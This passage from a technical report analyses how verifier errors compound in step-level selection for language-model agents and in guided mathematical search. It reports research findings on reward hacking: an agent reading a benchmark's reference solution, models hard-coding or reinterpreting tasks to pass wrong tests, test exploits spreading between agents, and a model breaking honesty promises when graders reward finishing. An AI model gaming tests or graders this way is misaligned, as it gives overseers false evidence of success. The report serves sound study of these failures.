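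Suppose that each *a* also carries a hidden 0.1% chance of spoiling the string. Among strings without a *c*, 82% are sound if the verifier has no preference between the good letters. With the biased verifier, 81% are sound under proportional sampling and 68% under best-of-8, so a bias that barely matters under proportional sampling substantially reduces the share of sound strings under best-of-8.

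Random noise in the verifier's scores makes best-of-n less sensitive to a small bias. If each candidate's score includes independent random error, and the verifier favors one of two equally good candidates by a tenth of the typical size of that error, the favored candidate wins only about 53% of the time. The worst case is therefore a verifier with little noise and a small, consistent bias.

Verifiers for agents have constant preferences. Bhandari and colleagues compared the actions their verifiers picked with random picks from the same candidates, and found that the verifiers preferred longer commands. This may be good judgement, since long commands often combine several useful operations. But if a verifier chooses between near-equal candidates by length alone, it favours the longer one on every turn.

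### Why the winning score is too high

People often confuse compounding with another effect of noise. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that if a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate. This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

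Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formula. Suppose n options are equally good, and the error in each score is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. The highest of n random points in an interval lies on average a fraction n/(n + 1) of the way up. The winner's score is therefore too high by

2ε × n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

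For eight candidates this is 0.78ε. More candidates bring it closer to ε.

The size of the effect depends on how close the options are in true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. If their true values are spaced 1 apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper understated the excess at every spacing between 0 and 3 because of a simulation error.) The winning score is therefore most inflated when the options are equally good and it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

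An inflated score does harm when a later calculation uses it. Thrun and Schwartz studied Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from the highest value among the actions that could follow it. Each update stores a maximum over noisy values, and the next update takes a maximum over these stored results. In a worst-case analysis with five actions, a path of 60 steps and a final reward of 1, learning is likely to fail unless ε is below about 0.0094. One of their neural networks often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* addresses the bias by keeping two estimates of each value. One estimate picks the action and the other supplies its value, which is sometimes too low.

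Tree search can pass the bias upward in the same way if it scores each state by the best score found below it. How fast the bias grows depends on where the noise enters. If only the final states have noisy scores, the bias rises with the number of final states but levels off. With eight branches at each of two levels, the highest-scoring of 64 equally good final states is overrated by 0.97ε, compared with 0.78ε for the highest-scoring of eight. If fresh noise enters at every level, as it does in Q-learning, each level can add another 0.78ε.

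A bias shared by all branches doesn't change which one wins, but exploring some branches more than others can. Of two equally good branches, the one with 64 explored end states will usually look better than the one with eight. An outer search loop has a similar problem if its scores are noisy and it never rescores old versions, because a version that scored well by luck can remain the starting point for all later work.

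Plain step-level selection doesn't pass the bias on to later steps, because the harness doesn't use the scores again after running the highest-scoring candidate. Noise in the scores still makes some choices worse.

This changes if the harness uses the scores for something else, such as deciding when to stop. Suppose it submits the work as soon as a score passes some threshold, and each check has a 2% chance of passing unfinished work. Over 50 independent checks of unfinished work, the agent has a 64% chance of submitting it. The verifier's error rate stays the same, but the risk grows with each check because a single false pass ends the run.

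### Adding up gains and losses

So far this report has mostly measured the verifier's errors as a distance from some ideal. A user is more likely to ask whether the agent succeeds more often with the verifier than without it. The performance-difference lemma, an identity from reinforcement learning, gives an exact answer, and Bhandari and colleagues apply it to step-level selection.

Let V(h) be the probability that the generator, continuing unaided from history h, completes the task. Let Q(h, a) be the same probability if the agent first takes action a. The advantage of the action is Q(h, a) − V(h), the amount by which it raises or lowers the unaided chance of success. For a run that ends in success or failure, the identity is

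success rate with selection − success rate without = the expected sum of the advantages of the chosen actions.

The average is over the histories that the selecting agent actually reaches. Bhandari and colleagues state the result with discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, but the reason it holds is easier to see without discounting. During a run with selection, the generator's chance of succeeding without further selection starts at its ordinary success rate and ends at 1 or 0. The advantages are the expected changes in this chance at each step, so on average they add up to the difference between its final and starting values.

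This gives Bhandari and colleagues' condition for selection to help: the advantage of the chosen actions must be positive on average over those histories. Selection can still help if the verifier makes bad choices at some steps, as long as better choices elsewhere outweigh them. It can even help when the verifier is wrong most of the time. Suppose one of eight candidates leads to success with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.5, and that these are typical of what the generator proposes. Choosing at random gives a success probability of 0.5125, while a verifier that finds the best candidate only 30% of the time raises it to 0.53.

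Bhandari and colleagues split the advantage into two parts. One is the gain that a perfect verifier would get from the n candidates, 0.0875 in this example. The other is the selection error, or how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best one, which averages 0.07 here. Selection helps if the average gain exceeds the average error. For a verifier that chooses at random, the two averages are equal, so its good and bad choices cancel over a run of any length and the success rate doesn't change.

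In their experiments, Qwen3.6 alone passed 47.5% of attempts at terminal tasks. With best-of-8 it passed 55.2%, averaged over two verifiers, in runs of about 34 turns. The advantages therefore added up to 7.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.23 points per turn. This small net effect may combine much larger gains and losses. In the merging task, which the unaided agent had passed all four times, the verifier's choices evidently added up to a loss of almost the entire pass rate.

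The identity is consistent with a success rate of 0.95^T. Suppose the generator alone never fails and the verifier introduces a fatal mistake at 5% of steps. The first step then lowers the success rate by 0.05. The second lowers it by 0.05 × 0.95, because 5% of runs have already failed, and so on. Over T steps these losses add up to 1 − 0.95^T, which leaves the same success rate as multiplying 0.95 by itself T times. The total loss can't exceed the generator's success rate without the verifier.

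By this measure, the preference for *a* in the letter example does no harm, because *a* and *b* have the same advantage. Without a verifier, the generator writes a correct 400-letter string with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹. With best-of-8 and the biased verifier, 94% of strings are correct. The verifier is still extremely useful, although the output is about 18 standard deviations from the right number of *a*s.

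However, this condition is a limited guarantee. It concerns the histories that the verifier's own choices produce, so testing the verifier on ordinary runs of the generator doesn't establish it. It also compares the agent only with the unaided generator. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which an error-free verifier leads beam search to a poor result. The generator writes 20 binary digits. If the first is 1, the reward is about 0.002 whatever follows. If the first is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and there is no reward otherwise. An unaided generator that starts with 0 earns about 0.001 on average, so the verifier correctly assigns a higher value to starting with 1.

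Best-of-n with this verifier therefore usually starts with a 1 and gets a reward of 0.002. This is slightly better than the unaided average, as the identity implies. But an agent that started with 0 could have used the same verifier to find the zeros at the end, and its reward would have been almost 500 times as large. Proportional sampling starts with 0 a third of the time, so it gets at least a third of the maximum reward on average. Best-of-n starts badly because the verifier's values are exact for a generator that continues alone, and the agent continues with the verifier's help.

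### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The strongest classical result in favour of compounding comes from imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out that the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. After a mistake, it may face a situation that the expert never entered and that it was therefore not trained to handle. Their upper bound on how much worse the learner does than the expert grows with the square of the number of steps.

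Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in familiar situations. If a mistake has no effect on later steps, the learner makes εT mistakes on average over T steps. If the first mistake causes it to get every later step wrong, the average is close to εT²/2 when εT is small. For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 in the first case and about 11 in the second.

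The bound grows with the square of the run's length because it adds up the loss from every wrong step. If only the run's success matters, the loss is at most the probability of making any mistake, which is below εT and is 39% in the example. That is a serious loss, but it does not grow with the square of the length. If the probability of any mistake in a whole run stays fixed as runs get longer, the loss needn't grow at all. A quadratic bound is therefore more relevant to harms that accumulate, such as money wasted at each step, than to whether a run succeeds.

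Most responses to the bound change how the learner trains. Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms that train over several episodes of interaction. Later methods let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the training data, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. An agent with fixed weights can't learn this way during a run, but a general language model has broader training than a narrow imitator, including many error messages and bug fixes.

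Step-level selection can also break a chain of mistakes. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command is a simple example of the pattern Ross and Bagnell describe. Bhandari and colleagues used a language model to look for such loops in runs on 36 hard tasks. It found them in 42% of Qwen3.6's unaided runs, and the share was 18 percentage points lower with best-of-8. The quadratic bound is a worst case that assumes nothing about recovery, so it doesn't predict how an agent will behave when the verifier is more likely to detect a loop than the generator is to leave it.

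The conditions for each kind of growth are as follows.

| Effect over a longer run | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels | The verifier's choices are unrelated to quality | Random picks leave the success rate unchanged |
| Cancels in one measure | Biases point in opposite directions at different steps | The number of *a*s returns to 200, but the strings still drift |
| Levels off | The agent repairs damage at a steady rate | Work stays sound about 91% of the time |
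| Stays bounded | The verifier is consistent, its error is limited everywhere, and the agent samples in proportion to its values | With ε = 0.1, the distance from the target never exceeds 0.44 |
| Adds | Each choice makes its own contribution to the result | About 0.23 percentage points of success per turn for Qwen3.6 |
| Amplifies | The same small bias applies afresh at every step | Rare strings become 40 times as common over 400 letters |
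| Amplifies | The search feeds the highest noisy score into the next calculation | Q-learning's values exceed the largest possible reward |
| Amplifies | One mistake makes later mistakes more likely, and the agent doesn't recover | About 11 mistakes in 50 steps instead of 0.5 |

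## How can one accepted error shape the rest of a run?

A wrong choice can affect the rest of a run by changing the environment, for example by leaving a faulty file. It also enters the history that the generator uses to propose its next candidates and that the verifier uses to judge them. Later errors then depend on earlier ones, so two runs that differ in one early choice can end very differently, which is called path dependence.

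### A two-state model

Suppose a run is either on course or off course, where "off course" means that the work contains an unrepaired mistake or relies on a dishonest shortcut. At each step, a run that is on course leaves it with probability a, and a run that is off course returns with probability r. If xₜ is the probability of being off course after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)xₜ + a(1 − xₜ).

For a run that starts on course, the probability after T steps is

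x_T = a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)^T].

With a = 0.01, the chance of ending off course is:

| Return probability r | After 40 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.02 | 23% | 33% |
| 0 | 33% | 98% |

If the return probability r is zero, this is the familiar calculation in which every mistake is permanent. For any higher r, the risk levels off at a/(a + r), which depends only on the ratio of the error probability a to r. In a long enough run, doubling r therefore helps as much as halving a. Over 40 steps, doubling r helps less than halving a, because mistakes near the end leave little time for recovery. Starting from r = 0.02, doubling r lowers the risk from 23% to 17%, and halving a lowers it to 13%.

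A verifier can change r a great deal. Suppose each candidate in an off-course run has a 10% chance of being a correction. An unaided agent then returns with probability 0.1 per step. With best-of-8 and a verifier that always prefers a correction, r rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the risk after 40 steps falls from 9% to under 2%. If the verifier always prefers to continue with the mistaken approach, the run returns only when all eight candidates are corrections. That almost never happens, so the risk rises to 33%. (These figures hold a at 0.01, although selection would usually change it too.)

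An average return probability can make the risk look much smaller than it is, because some mistakes, like the wrong labels in the merging task, cause no error message. Suppose half of all mistakes cause an error message and have a return probability of 0.5, while the other half are silent and have a return probability of 0.02. With the average of 0.26, the formula gives a 4% risk after 40 steps. The true risk is about 13%, almost all of it from silent mistakes.

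*When to Intervene* (2026) gives some idea of real recovery rates. It examines pairs of errors in the same run, where the agent had recovered from the first without help. Agents also recovered from 57% of the second errors, with a rate of 76% when both errors were of the same type and 48% when they were not. These are rates of eventual recovery, so they don't give r directly. If a typical error left 20 steps for recovery, a return probability of about 4% per step would produce the 57%. Agents that have already recovered once may also be better at recovering than others.

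### A shortcut the verifier kept choosing

Bhandari and colleagues describe a run in which the verifier led the agent off course and kept it there. The task, mteb-retrieve, was ambiguous about the expected answer. At turn 21, the verifier picked a candidate that searched for the benchmark's own published material, on the grounds that this material probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking candidates that retrieved the material and read the reference solution, and the run passed.

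Once the agent had begun looking for the published answer, the quickest way to pass was to keep looking. An honest attempt would have meant going back to the ambiguous task. This resembles the earlier three-step exploit with a verifier that rewards partial progress. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a verifier that rates actions by progress alone can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

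One case can't show how much the choice at turn 21 mattered. That choice may have made the later ones more likely, or the verifier might have selected the shortcut at any turn. Restarting the run many times from turn 21 with a different candidate would help separate these explanations. The case was also rare. Bhandari and colleagues found only one such retrieval of the benchmark's solution in 1,870 passing runs with step-level selection.

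### When the history and the environment disagree

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran restarts of this kind to separate the effects of the history and the environment. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state, edited either the history or the environment, and had a model continue from there.

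In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools. The researchers took 319 states in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries were right when the new model stopped. The grid was the same in every condition, and only the history differed:

| History given to the new model | Entries right at the end |
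|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong value visible | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note that names the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Edited so that the agent seems to have saved the correct value | 44% |

Hiding the mistake was worse than leaving it visible, even though the edited history contained the right answer. This may be because the model had no reason to revisit an entry that looked finished. But about two thirds of the loss fell on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain that part. The helpful note differed from the false edit in several ways besides being true, including its position and its appearance as a user message, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truth.

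In the second experiment, after an agent wrote to a database, the researchers kept or undid the change and, separately, showed the next model a message reporting success or failure. When the change had been undone, models completed 45% of tasks after a failure message and 28% after a false success message. When the change had been kept, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a false failure message. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, often added the same row again after a false failure message.

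False confidence also arose without any editing. In the grid task, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, but 393 of these still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved. The confirmation was accurate, but an agent or verifier that takes it as evidence that the value is correct has little reason to check the value again.

### Models that copy their own mistakes

A mistake in the history can also make new mistakes more likely, even if it has no effect on the environment. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers filled the history with answers, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. A correct addition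 to a wrong total counted as correct, so this measure excludes errors carried over from earlier turns.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse after a flawed one. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of errors makes further errors more likely.

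Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Current agents usually rely on such models, so self-conditioning in this simple form may matter less than it did. But an agent often can't ignore its earlier work, because it needs to know which files it has changed.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotations of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld. These figures include runs that simply repeated a mistake, and they don't show that earlier errors caused later ones.

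A model that reliably solves a problem may still fail it when the conversation contains earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times with and without such answers. With two wrong answers in the conversation, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem was almost unrelated to its accuracy without them (a correlation of 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

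Dependence between errors also affects estimates of how much retrying helps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call that has just failed, cites a model of retries fitted to software tasks, in which assuming independent retries overestimates the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points. Clearing the history before each retry would remove the failed call, but also whatever the agent had learned about why it failed.

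### Feedback that leads a model astray

In-context reward hacking happens when feedback in a model's context leads it to exploit a proxy for the intended goal, without any change to its weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, in which one model both wrote and judged college application essays. The model revised each essay five times in response to its own scores and comments, and human raters scored every version separately.

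With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge scored the revised essays well above the human ratings. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the judge's scores held steady. A separate copy of the judge, given each essay without the conversation, produced scores close to the human ratings. The inflation seems to have come from the shared conversation and not simply from how the model scores essays in general. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge were given different amounts of the conversation history. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

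Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. As a side effect, the tweets became more toxic, but the feedback did not measure toxicity.

These experiments used old models and subjective tasks. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems with some wrong tests. In each of 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that no correct program could pass either. At each turn, the model saw the result of one failing test and revised its program. The researchers scored the programs on hidden tests, which were all correct.

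All six models did worse in later turns than on their first attempt. For most, the largest drop came after the first round of feedback, and they didn't recover from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from turn to turn when the visible tests were correct. GPT-5's success rate went up and down because it often reversed a bad change once a correct test contradicted it.

Chen and colleagues counted 879 turns with exploitative changes for GPT-5 and 698 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5's were in only 30 problems, compared with 57 for Claude, and GPT-5 solved more problems overall. Counting bad steps would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order, as the two-state model predicts when one agent gets back on course more readily.

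For most of the models, the most common failure was reinterpreting the problem to fit the incorrect tests. Hard-coding the expected outputs was relatively rare. A wrong test can thus change how a model interprets the task, and that misinterpretation may affect the rest of its work.

### Verifiers that approve too easily

A run is more likely to stay off course if the verifier misses the error. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of agents' work in web browsing, computer use and robotics. The judges tended to approve flawed work, which the paper calls agreement bias, and some detected only half of the failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 ways of asking for a score, and in models that reasoned at length. It also appeared when the agent and the judge used different models.

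Agreement bias matters less when the verifier only compares candidates, because being equally lenient towards all eight doesn't change which one wins. It matters more when the harness uses the verifier to decide whether the work is finished or a run needs correcting. If a verifier misses half of all failures and its mistakes are independent, three checks will all miss the same failure only one time in eight. But if the mistakes share a cause, the verifier can approve the failed work all three times. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias did make majority voting less effective.

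An accepted error can also produce evidence that supports it, as the wrong labels did in the merging task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which studied programs that manipulated their tests. Most verifiers accepted more of these programs when told that the tests had passed, even though the manipulation had produced the pass.

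### Exploits that spread between agents

Hu and colleagues mainly studied whether agents copy exploits from one another. They trained small open models on documents about weaknesses in a test system, then rewarded them for passing its tests until they learned to manipulate it. Agents without this training then received passing programs from these models as examples and wrote programs for different tasks. The researchers counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

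With ten examples from one of the trained models, the share of programs that were exploits was 85% for Claude Opus 4.7, 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Exploits also spread through shared memory and written plans that other agents carried out.

The researchers then built chains in which each agent learned from the passing programs of the one before. Suppose a small share x of the available examples are exploits, and each agent sees k examples. The chance that it sees an exploit is about kx. Let θ be the probability that it copies an exploit after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it passes the tests without seeing any. The share of exploits among the next agent's passing programs is then about

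x × kθ/u.

Exploits become more common along the chain if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, kθ/u is 1.25 when agents pass 40% of tasks without an exploit and about 0.63 when they pass 80%. Exploits therefore spread more easily on hard tasks, where there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. This approximation assumes that each agent draws its examples at random and that θ and u stay fixed.

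In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the first exploits came from models deliberately trained to produce them. On hard tasks, exploits became more common along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, long after the trained model had left. The programs also gained more comments justifying the exploit, and the comments became more persuasive. An outer search loop that keeps high-scoring programs and shows them to the generator has a similar structure, so exploits might spread through its archive in the same way, though Hu and colleagues did not test this.

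### Drift and deliberate pursuit of the score

A run can exploit its verifier even if the generator isn't trying to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate on a scorer's mistakes. The chosen actions become part of the history and may then influence later candidates, for example if the verifier scores long commands higher and the generator imitates them. The comparison that revealed this bias in Bhandari and colleagues' verifiers can't detect a shift in the candidates themselves.

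A generator may also aim for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper measures this by training two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must have influenced them.

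The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model could either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results come from intermediate versions, not the released model, but they suggest that training can make a model more responsive to its grader.

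The same idea could distinguish the two causes in an agent. If the history stays the same and only the generator's beliefs about the verifier change, a generator that isn't seeking reward should propose much the same candidates as before. A reward-seeking generator would shift its candidates towards whatever it believed the verifier preferred.

The choice between step-level and run-level selection also matters much less when the generator deliberately pursues a multi-step exploit. In the earlier three-step example, the exploit was 58 times as likely under step-level selection as under run-level selection. Suppose the generator still starts the exploit with probability 0.01 but, once it has started, takes each of the other two steps with probability 0.9. Without selection, its chance of completing the exploit rises from one in a million to 0.8%. With best-of-8, the chance is 6.3% under run-level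 selection and 7.7% under step-level selection. Rejecting the last step also becomes much less effective, because the generator proposes it so often.

The specific danger of step-level selection is therefore that it can assemble an exploit the generator wouldn't have pursued. If the generator already pursues exploits, most of the problem comes from its training.

### How error messages and failed tests bring a run back

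Bhandari and colleagues describe several runs that recovered because the verifier chose an action that exposed a mistake. In a web-server task, the agent put two configuration lines in the wrong order at turn 4. At turn 5, all eight candidates wrote the next file, but only three also tested the configuration. The verifier picked one of those three, the test failed, and the agent corrected the order at turn 6.

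In another task, the agent had to make an old package work with a newer version of NumPy, a numerical library. One test failed, and all eight candidates described the failure as unrelated to the task. Five rechecked parts that already worked, but the verifier picked one that read the failing code, and all the tests eventually passed. Three of the four unaided runs submitted work that failed the package's tests.

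Selection seems to help more with visible failures than with conflicting evidence. On the 36 hard tasks mentioned earlier, a language-model judge found that Qwen3.6 retried a failed step without diagnosing it in 44% of unaided runs, and that this share was 22 percentage points lower with best-of-8. The judge also found that the agent ignored a result contradicting a passing check in 46% of unaided runs. Best-of-8 lowered that share by only 4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

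Better verifiers can also lead agents to backtrack. Andrade and colleagues had a judge describe what success would look like before it saw the agent's work. Supervision by this judge raised a web agent's task completion rate by 9 percentage points, partly because the agent backtracked more often.

Errors are easier to recover from in some tasks than in others. Chen and colleagues assume that programming over several turns is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a model that writes a bad program loses at most the reward for that turn, because it can write a correct one on the next. This assumption is reasonable when each turn produces a whole new program, but it describes an ideal model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding can prevent a real model from recovering in a single step. An irreversible action may make recovery impossible.

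Failed tests can push an agent towards an exploit. Hu and colleagues showed agents ten examples from a model trained to exploit the tests, then let them revise programs that had failed. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt, but it did so during revision in about 25% of the tasks where that attempt failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 19%.

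## What happens when a learned verifier guides many steps of reasoning?

Mathematics problems are a simpler test of step-level search than agent tasks. Researchers can check the final answer exactly. The generator also gets no feedback from an environment, so only the generator and the verifier can cause or repair errors. Most of the experiments below use process reward models, which are trained process verifiers. Most of the generators are small models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

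### A lead that becomes a deficit

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes several complete solutions. They tested two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each with the two kinds of verifier described earlier: a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a step checker. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems rated in difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5.

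The search kept b partial solutions at each step and drew eight continuations of each, so it ended with b complete solutions. Yu and colleagues compared these with b solutions from repeated sampling. They measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the b solutions is right.

With b = 1, the search is step-level best-of-8, the same design as the agent loop. It solved many more problems than a single unaided attempt. On GSM8K the step checker gave it a lead of more than 20 percentage points. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search trailed by about 5 points with the step checker and 10 with the value model. On MATH, DeepSeekMath's lead or deficit in percentage points was:

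| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Step checker, 1 solution | Step checker, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
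| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions mostly grew with difficulty. It was also larger when the researchers had left the tested level out of training, though by only one or two points for the step checker. The step checker may have done worse overall because of its training data, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy and missing some labels.

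Coverage can overstate the value of repeated sampling. Solutions written independently vary more than solutions that share their early steps, and this variety raises coverage even if nobody can tell which solution is right. Coverage is a reasonable measure for formal proofs, where a proof checker can pick out the correct solution, but without such a checker the user still has to choose among 32 answers.

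Counting only finished solutions, however, favors the search, which writes eight candidates for every path it keeps. Its 32 solutions therefore require roughly as much writing as 256 independent ones. Likewise, at b = 1, the search leads a generator that wrote about an eighth as much. A fairer comparison is with best-of-n on complete solutions, using the same verifier.

### Step-level search against best-of-n

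Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a PaLM 2 generator and up to 256 solutions per MATH problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. They also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them unaided. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better in the next two groups, and neither method helped much in the hardest group.

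Later studies found little difference in accuracy between searching step by step and choosing among complete solutions. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and its matching verifier on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8, which picks one of eight complete solutions, got 72.7% right. Beam search with four paths got about 71.8%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a step by the finished solutions that follow from it, got 71.2%. Neither search differed from best-of-8 by a statistically significant amount, but both generated considerably more text. Plain step-level selection was slightly but significantly worse than best-of-8, with 71.6% for six candidates per step and 71.2% for twenty.

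Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found that tree search scored slightly higher than best-of-n but generated more text. On GSM8K, best-of-n scored 81.9%, beam search 82.8% with about twice as much text, and Monte Carlo tree search 83.8% with 13 times as much. On MATH, beam search beat best-of-n by 37.8% to 35.2%. However, adding up the verifier's scores for all finished solutions with the same answer, and returning the answer with the highest total, closed most of that gap, scoring 37.2% with no extra text.

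In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026), step-level beam search did better relative to best-of-n at the larger budget, which doesn't fit the idea that larger budgets always favour best-of-n. The paper compares the two methods on four benchmarks with two small generators. With 16 solutions, beam search was ahead in one of the eight comparisons, tied in one and behind in six. With 64, it was ahead in four, tied in one and behind in three. One possible reason is that the larger search kept 16 paths at each step instead of four, so a single misjudgement by the verifier mattered less. Half of these comparisons use AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

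The best method can depend on the verifier and on the size of the generator. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator, search improved steadily with more computation under two families of verifier but did worse than a simple majority vote under two others. It also reports that, among Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, search worked better for the small ones and best-of-n for the large ones. This fits Snell and colleagues' result if difficulty is relative to the generator, since most of these problems are easy for a large model.

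### Early steps are the hardest to judge

In Cinquin and colleagues' measurements, their verifier was least reliable early in a solution, although they write that it becomes less reliable with reasoning depth. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a solution that is sound so far can still go wrong later. Suppose half of all solutions fail, and the fatal mistake is equally likely to come at any point. Halfway through, even the scores of a verifier that detected every mistake already made would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the final result. The lower correlation makes early scores a weak basis for discarding a solution permanently, but it doesn't show that the verifier is worse at spotting errors in early steps.

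The verifier's scores also correlated more strongly with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, the two kinds of problem in its training data, than on the other sets. About 30 steps before the end, the correlation was similarly low for both groups.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten correct solutions to each problem and found that verifier scores varied widely among the ten, especially on hard problems. They blame this partly on how the training labels are made. The label for a partial solution comes from a few attempts to finish it, and luck affects how many succeed. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution, so unstable scores can make it jump between solutions and leave good ones unfinished. This might explain why best-first search scored only 46% in Cinquin and colleagues' tests, although it did about as well as best-of-n in Wang and colleagues' own tests.

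### Does the damage multiply?

Joo and Klabjan prove that, under some assumptions, verifier errors compound over the steps of a search. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. At each step the search may lose its last viable path, either because the generator proposes no viable candidate or because a nonviable candidate outranks every viable one. If this happens with probability at least δ at every step, the chance that the search is still viable after T steps is at most (1 − δ)^T. Keeping w paths makes a loss less likely, because w nonviable candidates must then outrank every viable one, but the bound still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

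This repeats the 0.95^T calculation, including its assumption that no mistake can be repaired. A written solution can nearly always be repaired, because the generator can mark an earlier step as wrong and start again. Under Joo and Klabjan's definition, such a solution was viable all along. For a generator that often corrects itself, δ could therefore be very small until the solution runs out of space. The small generators in these experiments probably corrected themselves much less often than current reasoning models do.

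As with 0.95^T, a low value may only mean that the problem is hard. If the generator rarely proposes a good step, δ is high even with a perfect verifier.

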